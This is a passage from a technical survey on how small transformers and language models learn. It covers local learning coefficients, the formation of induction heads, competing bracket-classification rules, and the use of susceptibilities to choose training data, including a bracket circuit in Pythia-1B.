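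### Whether λ predicted the transition

Training curves published by Raventós and colleagues in 2023 had already shown that these networks could approach ridge regression and then move away from it, and Panwar and colleagues described this again in 2024. Carroll and colleagues used λ to interpret the transition afterwards. Their test could still have failed, for example if λ had been lower for the dMMSE networks than for ridge regression throughout the range where ridge regression appeared first. But the test required estimates from finished networks, so it could not have forecast what a new run would do.

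The formula also predicts the wrong timing if applied literally. With 128 rules, four examples almost always identify the right one. Ridge regression still has four of the eight directions undetermined after four examples, so its average squared error is about 4 or more. Averaged over all 16 positions, the two methods differ in loss by roughly 0.5 or more. Even if the λ of dMMSE were higher by 10,000, the two free energies would cross after about 250,000 sequences, or 240 training steps. The network kept improving on new rules until step 14,700, after 15 million sequences. The delay therefore probably depends on how quickly gradient descent can build the more accurate solution. Carroll and colleagues claim only a qualitative resemblance to Bayesian learning, and write that the exact role of λ in training is still unknown.

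Hoogland and colleagues instead used λ to divide the run into stages without any information about the final mechanism, which is the stronger form of tracking defined earlier. They needed separate measurements of the network's behaviour and weights to find out what had changed in each stage. Neither paper used ablation to identify a complete circuit for ridge regression or dMMSE, so the evidence that the networks switch between these methods comes mainly from the networks' predictions.

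A theory of the training process might predict more. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) calculates how test loss changes during training in a simplified model. For rules with ten numbers and sequences of 100 examples, the test loss rises during training when there are ten rules but falls steadily when there are 100 rules.

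## Induction heads: the data that produce them and the stages in which they form

Nobody had traced the complete circuit that let the regression transformers in the previous section learn from examples in their input. Researchers have found the circuit for a simpler kind of in-context learning, continuing a phrase that occurred earlier in the text, and confirmed it by ablation. This circuit forms in ordinary language models as well as in models trained on artificial tasks.

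### How the circuit continues a phrase

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at every position. If a story introduces a character called Mara Quill and the model reads "Mara" again some pages later, an induction circuit predicts "Quill", even if the name never occurred in the training data.

The circuit needs attention heads in two different layers. A head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key from each earlier position, and copies a value from the positions whose keys match best. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head at the position of "Quill" attends one position back and copies "Mara" forward. The residual stream at that position then contains both "Quill" and the information that "Mara" came before it. At the second "Mara", the query of an induction head in the later layer matches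 the key from the position preceded by "Mara", so the head copies "Quill" to the output.

The induction head needs the previous-token head, because without it nothing at the position of "Quill" would match a search for "Mara". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites ablation experiments in which induction heads causally supported in-context learning in attention-only models (transformers without feed-forward layers).

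In 2022, Olsson and colleagues reported that induction heads appear abruptly and early in training in language models of many sizes, as long as the model has at least two layers. The loss fell and in-context learning improved sharply at around the same time. They argued that induction heads were mainly responsible for in-context learning in general, a claim now in dispute. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, cite later work that attributes learning from a few worked examples to a different set of heads.

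### Which data produce it

A circuit that copies earlier phrases is useful only if phrases recur. Chan and colleagues showed in 2022 that in-context learning of image labels became stronger when the training data were bursty (similar items appeared in clusters), when the items within a class varied, and when class labels changed over time. The same conditions weakened the network's tendency to store the labels in its weights.

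Aoyama and colleagues measured how repetition in training text affects language models. They generated the text from the word-pair statistics of web pages and controlled two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A, where A was followed by another token B. Reliability is the probability that B follows A again. They trained 60 two-layer models, one for each combination of frequency and reliability, and scored each model by how strongly its best head attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current token.

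The models fell on two sides of a boundary. The fitted score reaches one half where

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

If 1% of tokens are repeats of this kind, B has to follow about 89% of the time for induction heads to form. The required reliability falls to 37% at a frequency of 10% and to 16% at a frequency of 90%. Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 90%, but not with a frequency of 90% and a reliability of 10%, although 9% of the tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases.

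Repetition alone was not sufficient. When each token in fully synthetic data was otherwise independent of the one before, no induction heads formed according to this score, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Some other measures showed partial induction-like behaviour in that data. Close to the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only if the data had a few very common tokens and many rare ones, as real languages do, and also contained groups of tokens with similar uses.

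These experiments identify data that will or won't produce a known circuit. They come close to control in the sense defined earlier. The next section covers experiments that reweight data to speed up or block the circuit.

### Why the loss stays flat and then drops

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied the abrupt formation of induction heads in two-layer, attention-only transformers. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The network had to give that character's label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so memorising them didn't help. For a long time the network only narrowed the answer down to the two labels in the sequence, which made it right half the time. Then the loss dropped suddenly, induction heads formed, and accuracy reached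 99.99%.

To find out what caused the delay, Singh and colleagues fixed parts of the computation at their correct values from the start of training and let the network learn the rest. This method, which they call clamping, gives stronger evidence than watching a normal run because it changes what the network has to learn.

When only the final copying step had to be learned, the loss fell smoothly, with no plateau. When only the matching of queries to keys had to be learned, the curve was also close to a smooth exponential. When the researchers supplied the previous-token head and left matching and copying to be learned, the loss still dropped suddenly, over about 75,000 steps, compared with about 200,000 in the unclamped network. They conclude that the sudden change comes from three parts that each learn smoothly in isolation: the previous-token head, the match and the copy.

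A product of three numbers behaves in the same way. Suppose the output is abc, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent gives

da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

and similar equations for b and c, so each number grows slowly while the others are small. Let every number that still has to be learned start at 0.01:

| Numbers still to be learned | Time until they reach ½ |
|---|---|
| a | 0.7 |
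| a and b | 4.1 |
| a, b and c | 98 |

In the last case, the loss falls by 0.2% in the first 90 units of time and by more than 90% in the next ten. The three numbers grow throughout, but their product stays close to zero until all of them are fairly large. Linear networks with three weight matrices have a plateau for the same reason.

Clamping also showed how the data affect when the circuit forms. Adding more kinds of character delayed the circuit because matching took longer to learn, and adding more labels delayed it because copying took longer to learn. In each case, the other operation was unaffected.

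The finished networks contained several induction heads that did the same job. Removing any head except the strongest hardly changed the accuracy, and removing the strongest lowered it by only about 1%. With only the strongest head left, accuracy was 98%. Anyone who ablated the heads one at a time could have concluded that most of them did nothing. When Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one active head in the second layer, each head could learn the task, though more slowly than the full network. The additional heads therefore seem to speed up learning, even though the final network doesn't need them.

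### Calculating when it will form

The clamping experiments explain why there is a delay but not how long it lasts. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derive how its length depends on N, the number of item-label pairs the network has to search. They simplify the transformer so that its weights can move in only 19 directions, whatever the transformer's size. In training, only three of these directions grew large, one for each part of the circuit. Training those three alone gave almost the same loss curve, but the loss dropped slightly earlier.

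The circuit's three parts form in the reverse of the order in which it uses them. Copying forms first, after a time proportional to N. An untrained softmax head averages over all the positions it can attend to, so the correct label gets a weight of roughly 1/N, which is enough to give copying a gradient from the start. The plateau in Singh and colleagues' networks looks like this stage, because the networks had learned to output labels from the sequence but not how to select the correct one.

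Matching forms next. It depends on the faint trace of each item that an untrained first layer leaves at the position of the item's label, so its gradient is proportional to 1/N² and its formation time is proportional to N². The previous-token head forms last, and it forms quickly because the rest of the circuit can already use its output. For long sequences, doubling the number of pairs should therefore roughly quadruple the time the whole circuit takes to form, and the measured times approached this scaling.

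The proof of the timing assumes that only the three parts are trained, all input vectors are perpendicular, all weights start at zero, and the correct pair is always the last one. Muşat and colleagues suggest that burstiness might help by bringing related items closer together, which would shorten the effective context, but they have not tested this.

For real text, Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula to training runs instead of deriving one. If each update uses B sequences of C tokens, induction heads begin to form after about

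U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

updates. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, that is about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the sequence length lowers the number of updates to about 1,800 but raises the number of tokens to 60 million. The formula's values correlated at 0.986 with the observed ones, for models between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, and the size of the model had no significant effect.

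The two results seem to disagree, since longer sequences delay the circuit in one and bring it forward in the other, at least when time is counted in updates. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with a 2025 study of associative recall by Zucchet and colleagues. A longer passage of natural text gives the model more tokens to learn from at each update and contains more repeated pairs, but it also makes the right token harder to find. In the task of Muşat and colleagues, the network answers one question per sequence regardless of length, so extra pairs only add distractors.

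An engineer could use the fitted formula to forecast, before a run starts, when induction heads will form. However, the formula applies to a circuit researchers already knew about, and it includes no property of the text, so it can't predict how the timing would change with a much less repetitive corpus. In a separate test on natural text, passages with more repeated pairs produced stronger induction heads but did not significantly change when the heads appeared.

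### A transition in the posterior

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, take a Bayesian approach to one half of the circuit, the previous-token head. Their network has a single attention layer and must output, at each position, the token before it. They calculate the posterior over attention patterns, which depends on how well each pattern fits the data and on the total prior probability of the parameter settings that produce it.

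With few training sequences, the posterior favours attending equally to the whole sequence. Past a critical number of training sequences, it switches abruptly to favouring attention only to the previous token. For long sequences of L tokens, the critical number grows roughly like L(ln L)². With sequences of 25 tokens and a vocabulary of five, the switch came at about 300 training sequences.

Lavie and colleagues then trained networks with Adam on datasets of different sizes, and the finished networks switched at the predicted dataset size, so the theory held for gradient-based training as well as for the posterior. In the superposition networks, by contrast, the clearest switch in the posterior never occurred during training. Lavie and colleagues' result compares finished networks across dataset sizes, so it doesn't predict when the switch would occur within one run.

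Without softmax, the network first learned to attend equally to everything, and the previous-token pattern then developed gradually as the dataset grew. Theories that leave out softmax to simplify the mathematics may therefore miss the abrupt change seen with softmax.

Like SLT, this calculation makes a solution's posterior weight depend partly on how many parameter settings produce it, but it doesn't use λ. It assumes a very wide network and strong regularisation. It also rewards copying the previous token directly, whereas in a language model the copy helps induction only if a later head uses it.

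Lavie and colleagues argue that such an abrupt transition gives no warning, which would limit how well anyone could monitor a model for new capabilities. The clamping experiments suggest that there is warning over training time, because the separate parts improve smoothly before the loss drops. There is more direct evidence of early changes in a small language model.

### Five stages in a small language model

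Hoogland and colleagues, whose regression transformer appeared in the previous section, used the same method on a language model. It had two attention-only layers and about 3 million parameters, and they trained it on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. They again divided training at the points where the curve of estimated λ levelled off, and then looked for changes in the network:

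| Stage ends at step | Change in loss | Change in estimated λ | What changed in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | It learned which token tends to follow each token |
| 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | It learned common phrases of three and four tokens |
| 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
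| 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

In the first stage, the model predicted the next token from the current token alone, using bigram statistics. To learn longer phrases, it had to use the order of the tokens. Deleting its information about position raised the loss only from the second stage on.

Also in the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit started to write to and read from the same part of the residual stream. This happened before their attention patterns or the model's predictions showed any sign of induction. Someone who knew which heads to compare would therefore have had some warning of the transition while this model was training.

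Other random seeds gave similar stages, as in the regression experiment. Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that the changes in λ caused the changes in the network.

The free energy formula fits the direction of most of these changes, since the loss fell and λ rose in four of the five stages, but it does not fit the timing. In the fourth stage, the loss fell by 0.40 and λ rose by 8.62. If the other terms are equal, these two effects balance at about 100 examples. The model had already trained for 8,500 steps when this stage began, so a Bayesian learner would have preferred the induction circuit much earlier. The delay more plausibly comes from interacting parts, as in the clamping experiments.

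### Measuring λ for one head at a time

A single value of λ for a whole network can't locate a change within it. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore restrict the measurement in two ways. They let only the weights V of one component vary and freeze the rest, and they may replace the training data with another distribution q. If vol(t) is the volume of settings of V that change the loss on q by less than t, the refined coefficient is

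λ(V, q) = −log₂[vol(t/2) / vol(t)]

in the limit as t goes to zero. This is the same exponent as before, measured for one component.

The refined values of the parts need not add up to the value for the whole. For the loss (u + v)², each weight has λ = ½ when the other is frozen, but the pair also has λ = ½ rather than 1, because a change in one weight can cancel a change in the other. Measuring each part with the rest of the network frozen leaves out this compensation.

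Wang and colleagues applied the method to the same kind of two-layer language model. The heads' curves were similar at first and then separated. A standard clustering algorithm, given only these curves, sorted the heads into groups that matched their roles. Some heads attended to the previous token, some to the current one, and some performed induction. The remaining heads mostly stored multigrams, which are common combinations of tokens that may have other tokens between them, such as an opening bracket and its closing bracket.

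In the second layer, induction heads ended with low λ and multigram heads with high λ, and heads that had memorised more multigrams tended to have higher λ. This fits interpreting λ as a description length, because an induction head needs only one short rule for every repeated phrase, while a multigram head's list gets longer with each phrase it memorises.

Wang and colleagues tested two predictions by measuring λ on computer code instead of the training text. Code repeats variable names and fixed expressions, so they expected induction heads to have a higher λ on code, and heads that store multigrams uncommon in code to have a lower one. Both predictions were correct. The two induction heads, which had almost equal values on the training text, also had different values on code. Ablation supported this difference, since the head with the higher value on code mattered more for repeated patterns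 with punctuation and special characters.

The estimates have the weaknesses described earlier. Wang and colleagues use them only to rank the heads, and they have reason to expect the ranking to be correct but can't guarantee it. The definition also requires the network to be at a minimum of the loss on code, which is unlikely for a trained network. The agreement with ablation is therefore important evidence that the differences between heads are real.

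### The multigram circuit

The refined coefficient also led to the discovery of a previously undescribed circuit. A one-layer transformer can learn simple multigrams, because each needs only one head. More complex ones may need heads in different layers to work together. Wang and colleagues used text generated by a one-layer model as the data q, so that λ would mainly reflect the simple multigrams.

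Late in training, this value fell unusually far for the first-layer multigram heads. This was surprising because ablation showed that these heads still mattered for predicting multigrams. The proposed explanation was that they had stopped predicting some multigrams themselves and begun to supply information to second-layer heads.

To test this, Wang and colleagues looked at a second-layer head that helps to close brackets. They replaced the signals from the first-layer multigram heads with average values, but only in the bracket head's input. This raised the loss on nested brackets, such as "(a (b) c)", from about the stage of training when they expected the roles to change. By the end of training, it had little effect on brackets without nesting. A separate measure showed that the second-layer multigram heads read more from the first-layer ones during the stage in which induction heads formed.

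In this case λ not only tracked a known structure but also pointed to heads whose role had changed. Interventions then showed what those heads were doing. But the researchers still had to choose suitable data and propose the mechanism.

### Why a fall in λ can have several causes

The induction heads formed while λ was rising, but λ fell slightly as the previous-token heads began to form. The fall was clearer in small transformers that sort lists of numbers. In a network with one layer and two attention heads, the estimated λ began to drop around step 1,000, as the heads divided the numbers between them and each copied only certain ranges. The experimenters interpreted this as a simpler solution, since each head had fewer numbers to handle.

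Other versions of the experiment complicate that interpretation. A network with only one head can't divide the work between heads, yet its λ also dropped after the network reached perfect accuracy, though by less. In the two-head network, the attention patterns sharpened into clear regions long after λ had settled. When the training data contained errors, the two heads developed nearly opposite patterns and λ did not fall at all. A transformer that learned running totals instead of sorting went straight to its final structure, while λ rose and then levelled off.

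λ can move in either direction because it records a net change. Suppose a new circuit depends on 20 weights that previously had no effect, and its formation makes 30 other weights irrelevant. If each weight counts for ½, the new dependence adds 10 to λ and the freed weights subtract 15. The total falls by 5 while a circuit is forming. With the two numbers reversed, it would rise by 5. A fall can also occur without any new circuit, for example if weight decay removes unused weights, and an estimate made away from a minimum may partly reflect the slope of the loss.

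Measuring groups of heads separately can reveal changes that would partly cancel in a combined measurement. In the third stage of the language model's training, the λ of the first-layer multigram heads on text from the one-layer model began to fall, while that of the second-layer heads rose.

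## Two rules for classifying brackets: choosing the algorithm by choosing the data

In most experiments so far, researchers trained a network and then compared what it learned with a theory. A harder test is to use the theory to change what the network learns. This test needs a task with two solutions that fit the training data equally well but that researchers can tell apart afterwards.

### Two rules that agree on every training string

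In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to label strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training labels. Equal-Count labels a string true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Nested also requires each closing bracket to have an earlier opening bracket to match.

One can check both rules by tracking a height that rises by 1 at each opening bracket and falls by 1 at each closing one. Equal-Count requires the height to end at zero, and Nested also requires that it never drop below zero.

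| String | Height after each bracket | Equal-Count | Nested | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | Training |
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | False | False | Training |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | Testing only |

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a network could reach perfect training accuracy by following either rule. Li and colleagues kept strings like `())(`, which satisfy Equal-Count but not Nested, for a separate test set of 1,000. A network that follows Nested labels them all false and scores 1 on this test, while one that follows Equal-Count labels them all true and scores 0.

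### What affected the choice of rule

Li and colleagues trained 270 networks with one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay, including none. They trained each combination 15 times, with different starting weights and data orders. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kinds seen in training. On the test strings, they clustered near one rule or the other.

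Depth and weight decay had the largest effects. One-layer networks never learned Nested. Deeper networks could learn either rule, and two-layer networks tended towards Nested more than three-layer networks did. Weight decay made Equal-Count more common in one-layer and three-layer networks but made Nested more common in two-layer networks. Even with these settings fixed, the random seed could change which rule a network learned. Neither rule is therefore simpler in every network, which fits the earlier warning from Lau and colleagues that λ depends on how a particular model uses its weights.

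A small third cluster of networks, with one layer and no weight decay, followed neither rule on the test strings. They classified a string as true if it began with an opening bracket. This shortcut gets only half of the false training strings right, so the networks can't have relied on it for strings like those in training. Li and colleagues suggest that it was left over from early in training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on the kinds of strings in the training data.

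The same ambiguity occurs in language. To turn "the dog that can bark will sleep" into a question, we move "will", the main verb's auxiliary, not "can", the first auxiliary. In simpler sentences, the main verb's auxiliary is also the first one, so both rules produce the same question. Li and colleagues trained 79 language models on such ambiguous sentences, and these models also split into two groups. In similar experiments, *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that some runs kept switching between the rules while their training loss and their accuracy on familiar sentences stayed steady. The rule such a run ends with can therefore depend on when training stops.

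### A rule is not yet a circuit

Scores on the test strings show which rule a network follows but not how it computes the answer. Li and colleagues used only familiar strings to look for attention heads that distinguish positions with negative height from other positions. They found that networks with such heads usually followed Nested on the test strings.

They then made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. This lowered the test score in networks with heads that consistently attended to the negative positions, as one would expect if those heads helped to apply the rule. A more common kind of head attended to negative positions only if the string ended at a negative height, and otherwise to the rest. The same ablation raised the test score in networks with these heads, so the heads hindered Nested even though their presence was a reliable sign of it.

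The ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so a researcher who tested only those strings might have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues did not isolate a complete circuit for either rule, and different networks may follow Nested through different mechanisms. The retraining experiments described below therefore control which rule a network learns, but may affect which circuit it learns only indirectly.

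### Susceptibility as a response and as a covariance

To choose training data deliberately, we need to know how a solution responds when the data change. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this response using susceptibility, a quantity borrowed from physics. A material's magnetic susceptibility is the rate at which its magnetisation changes as an external field grows. For a neural network, a small shift in the data distribution takes the place of the field.

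Let h be the share of the data that comes from a new source, and let φ(w) be some measurable property of a network with weights w, such as its loss when only one attention head varies. Baker and colleagues define the susceptibility as

χ = (1/nβ) × the derivative of ⟨φ⟩ with respect to h, at h = 0

Here ⟨φ⟩ is the average of φ over the posterior around the trained network, and nβ is the same factor as in the estimator for λ. They also prove that

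χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where ΔL(w) is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the original data. The reason is that a small increase in h multiplies the posterior weight of each setting by exp(−nβhΔL(w)), up to a constant. Settings with low ΔL gain weight, so the average of φ rises if φ tends to be high where ΔL is low.

The covariance can be estimated using samples from the original posterior alone, so one set of SGLD samples is enough to estimate the response to many possible changes in the data, including extra weight on a single training example, without retraining the network.

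The two definitions agree for the one-weight model with loss w². If φ is this loss, t = nβ, and the new source has loss 3w², then the mixture has loss (1 + 2h)w² and the average of w² is 1/(2t(1 + 2h)). The derivative of this average at h = 0 is −1/t, and dividing by t gives χ = −1/t². The covariance definition also gives −1/t², since ΔL = 2w² and the variance of w² is 1/(2t²).

The example also shows that this susceptibility isn't exactly the rate at which λ changes. The mixture's λ is 1/2 for every small h, but χ is negative. The two differ because φ always measures the original loss, whereas λ for the new data uses the new loss. Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility more loosely, as "a kind of" rate of change of λ.

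### Working backwards from a solution to the data

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use susceptibilities in reverse. They collect the properties they want to change into a list μ and the possible changes to the data into a list h. For small changes,

dμ = χ dh

where χ is now a table with one row for each property and one column for each change to the data. To get a desired dμ, they solve for the data:

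dh = χ⁺ dμ

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. There are usually far more training examples than properties, so many different changes to the data would give the same result. The pseudoinverse gives the one with the smallest sum of squared changes in weight.

For the brackets, the two properties are the complexities of the Nested and Equal-Count solutions, as measured by λ. Suppose there are only three training examples, with these effects:

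| Example | Effect on Nested's complexity | Effect on Equal-Count's complexity | Prescribed change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | −0.1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | +0.1 |
| C | 2 | −2 | −0.4 |

The aim is to lower Nested's complexity by 0.9 and raise Equal-Count's by the same amount. The weights in the last column change Nested's complexity by −0.2 + 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.9 and Equal-Count's by −0.1 + 0.2 + 0.8 = +0.9. Adding (0.2, −0.2, −0.1) to the three weights would leave both results the same but make the total change larger.

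In this example, each prescribed change is one tenth of the gap between the two effects. Such a simple rule holds exactly when the two rows of the table are uncorrelated and equally large. Wang and Murfet use the gap as an approximation in general, so they add examples that raise the unwanted solution's λ more than the wanted one's. The posterior favours lower λ at equal loss, so it should then shift towards the wanted solution.

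### Changing the weight of induction tokens

Wang and Murfet's first experiment used the two-layer language model of the previous section. Baker and colleagues had measured the susceptibility of each of its 16 heads to many tokens and looked for the main patterns of variation. In all four networks they trained with different seeds, the second pattern separated the heads of the induction circuit from the rest. Among the tokens, it separated repeated phrases from word endings. It accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, because the heads respond to most tokens in much the same way.

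Wang and Murfet scored the training tokens on this second pattern. They then trained four networks from scratch for each of four weightings, which multiplied the loss on the tokens most strongly associated with induction by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens with intermediate scores got intermediate weights.

With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed sooner than in the unchanged networks and matched repeated phrases more strongly. Networks with weight 1 typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with weight 4 often had three. The previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. Removing the induction tokens also changed the heads' responses to other tokens, such as parts of words and numbers, so the intervention affected more than one circuit.

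These results agree with the prediction, but much of the prediction can be made without a theory of the posterior. A network that gets no training signal from repeated phrases is unlikely to learn to continue them. Aoyama and colleagues had already prevented induction heads from forming by making repetition rare or unreliable. Baker and colleagues give a simple text rule for finding tokens that continue a repeated phrase, which selects the second token of a repeated pair if it follows the first no more than 5% of the time in general. Wang and Murfet did not compare their weighting with one based on this rule, or with a weighting of equally many tokens chosen at random.

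In two other tests, they edited the training text without calculating any weights. When they replaced runs of spaces with single spaces, a group of space tokens lost its orderly arrangement in a map of the network's susceptibilities. Inserting long runs of closing curly brackets caused a similar group to form for brackets. They chose both edits by inspecting the map, and they present the tests as checks that changing the data leads to measurable changes in structure.

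The calculation picked out the relevant tokens from measurements on the network, without anyone writing a rule for induction, so it could help with a pattern that nobody knows how to describe. But calculating the weights took about 500 times as much computation as training the language model, and researchers had identified the second pattern as induction by comparing it with a circuit they already knew.

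### Adding near-misses to the bracket data

The bracket experiment is a better test because the new data never contain strings that the two rules classify differently. Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings in 30 of Li and colleagues' networks. For each string, they compared the average susceptibility in the three networks with the highest test scores, which followed Nested, with the average in the three with the lowest, which followed Equal-Count.

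Two kinds of string stood out, and both are false under either rule. An "almost nested" string is a properly nested string followed by two extra closing brackets, such as `(())))`. According to the susceptibilities, adding such strings should raise λ for Nested. In an "almost equal" string, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two, and the height is below zero more often than above it, as in `))()`. Adding these should raise λ for Equal-Count.

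Wang and Murfet wrote rules to generate more strings of each kind and replaced some of the false strings in the original data with them. They estimated λ for 15 of the original networks on each dataset, then trained 100 new networks per dataset, one for each combination of ten sets of starting weights and ten data orders.

| Training data | New strings as a share of all false strings | Intended effect on λ | Measured effect on λ | Mean test score after retraining |
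|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | None | 0.310 |
| Almost nested added | 37% | Higher for Nested | Higher for Nested, hardly any change for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| Almost equal added | 70% | Higher for Equal-Count | Lower for both, especially Nested | 0.497 |

Adding almost nested strings changed λ as intended, and all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. This meets the first section's definition of control, because both the choice of strings and the rule they would favor came from the theory. But the method needed trained networks that followed each rule, so it could not have been used to select an algorithm that no network had yet learned.

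The second dataset also moved behaviour in the intended direction, although Wang and Murfet had tried to make Equal-Count more complex and instead made Nested simpler. They suggest that the changes to the data were too large for an approximation that assumes tiny ones, which is plausible because 70% of the false strings are new. The difference between the susceptibility and the change in λ may also have contributed.

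Predicting λ from susceptibilities worked for the first dataset but failed for the second. Predicting behaviour from λ gave the right direction for both, since the rule whose measured λ improved relative to the other became more common each time.

### How far the posterior predicts the outcome

The free energy formula doesn't explain the proportions. The original dataset had 200,000 strings, so if the losses and all other terms were equal, a difference of 1 in λ would make one rule 200,000 times as probable as the other. If the mean score of 0.310 means that about 31% of networks followed Nested, the two values of λ would have to differ by less than 0.1. The estimates of λ aren't accurate enough to establish a difference that small. More likely, gradient descent reaches different solutions from different starting points and stays there, as it did at pentagons in the superposition networks.

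Wang and Murfet also assume that both solutions have zero training loss, and so equal loss, but cross-entropy loss never reaches exactly zero, so the two losses may differ slightly. With 200,000 strings, a difference of 0.00001 in average loss changes the posterior odds by a factor of about 7. Measuring each solution's loss on each dataset would show whether differences in λ outweigh differences in loss.

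Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between gradient descent and the posterior is a hypothesis, and they count their results as further evidence for it. But a simpler explanation predicts the same outcomes. All the strings have even length, so unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets must differ by at least two. Both kinds of added string are therefore equally close to passing the Equal-Count test, but the almost equal strings are usually easier to recognize as not nested. Their running count of opening minus closing brackets usually spends much longer below zero, while an almost nested string's count drops below zero only at the last two brackets. Adding almost nested strings therefore makes Nested harder to learn accurately, and adding almost equal strings makes it easier. Someone could have used this reasoning to choose both datasets without sampling a posterior. They would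 also have expected the almost equal strings to help Nested directly, which the susceptibilities did not predict.

The first bracket may matter too. As printed, the recipe for almost equal strings requires that, after every bracket, the height has been below zero at least as often as above it, so every such string begins with a closing bracket. Nearly all almost nested strings begin with an opening one. The first-bracket shortcut that Li and colleagues found therefore helps on the second dataset and hurts on the first. About 55% of all 20-bracket strings on which the two rules disagree begin with a closing bracket, so a network that used only the shortcut would score about 0.55. Part of the rise to 0.497 could come from this shortcut and not from Nested. That is less likely because Li and colleagues saw finished networks use the shortcut only when they had one layer, but comparing each network's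 answers on test strings with different first brackets would show whether these networks used it.

Several other controls are missing. Both new datasets contain many repeated strings and fewer of the original false ones, so a fair comparison would replace the same number of false strings with copies of randomly chosen ones. A second control could add otherwise random strings whose bracket counts differ by two. Others could select strings by loss, by gradient or by hand, to test whether selecting them by susceptibility works better. None of the retraining runs tested whether the same data would have the same effect under a different optimiser.

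### Susceptibilities in other networks

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on another task. They trained a transformer to generate 16 × 16 grids of filled and empty squares in which a connected path of filled squares runs from bottom to top. They could vary the density of filled squares in the training data. The ordinary susceptibility mostly reflected how well the network had adjusted to the range of densities, so they isolated the contribution of squares that had to be filled for a path to exist. This contribution suggested that the network would learn about paths more effectively from sparser grids.

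Retraining on sparser grids made the network learn to generate connected paths faster, and retraining on denser grids slowed it down. Neither the loss nor the size of its gradient predicted this as cleanly as susceptibilities did. The agreement between the gradient for all squares at a given density and the gradient for the critical squares showed some of the same pattern. The experiment is better evidence that susceptibilities add information, although it changed how quickly one ability developed and didn't select between two algorithms.

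In a second experiment, the network predicted how colliding particles move. The susceptibility of its attention heads to stronger collisions changed sign while its errors on colliding particles were falling rapidly. The susceptibility of the whole network showed no such change, so the result depended on knowing which components to measure. Hitchcock and colleagues did not systematically test how much their results depend on the sampler's settings.

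Susceptibilities can also help discover structure that nobody has specified. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model, to measure susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context. They grouped tokens to which the attention heads responded similarly and found 510 clusters. The clusters often reflected a token's role rather than its spelling. For example, asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks used for emphasis fell into different clusters, while different variable names after a multiplication sign shared a cluster.

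About half of the clusters (259) matched features that a sparse autoencoder had found in a larger model, Pythia-70M. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express each of a model's activations as a combination of a few features. Gordon and colleagues caution against reading too much into the match rate, because each token belongs to at most one cluster but can have several features.

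The 510 clusters also stayed recognisable in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when Gordon and colleagues searched the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358 clusters in each. They suggest that sampling becomes harder in larger models, or that the models respond to so many patterns that the clusters are hard to tell apart. They reason that such clusters should form because tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should produce similar responses. However, they identified the clusters in finished networks and did not use ablation to test whether each one corresponds to a circuit.

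## A bracket-completion circuit in Pythia-1B: comparing geometry with interventions

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, used interventions alone to identify a circuit in Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion parameters. They then measured the loss around each component and checked whether the results agreed with the interventions. Because Pythia-1B has 154 public checkpoints, they could repeat the comparison throughout training. In the small language models described earlier, researchers had instead used the geometry to decide where to look for structure, then tested what they found by ablation.

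### A circuit that keeps track of open brackets

The task is to close nested brackets of four types. After `( [ ] {`, for example, the next closing bracket has to be `}`, and the one after that `)`. A program can do this with a stack, which is a list of the brackets that are still open. It adds each opening bracket to the top and removes the top one when a bracket closes. The bracket at the top determines which closing bracket is correct.

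Pythia-1B learned the task only indirectly, from text and source code. When the next token is a closing bracket, its top prediction is correct 59.5% of the time. Of its errors, 77% are opening brackets, which are usually also legal at that position. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

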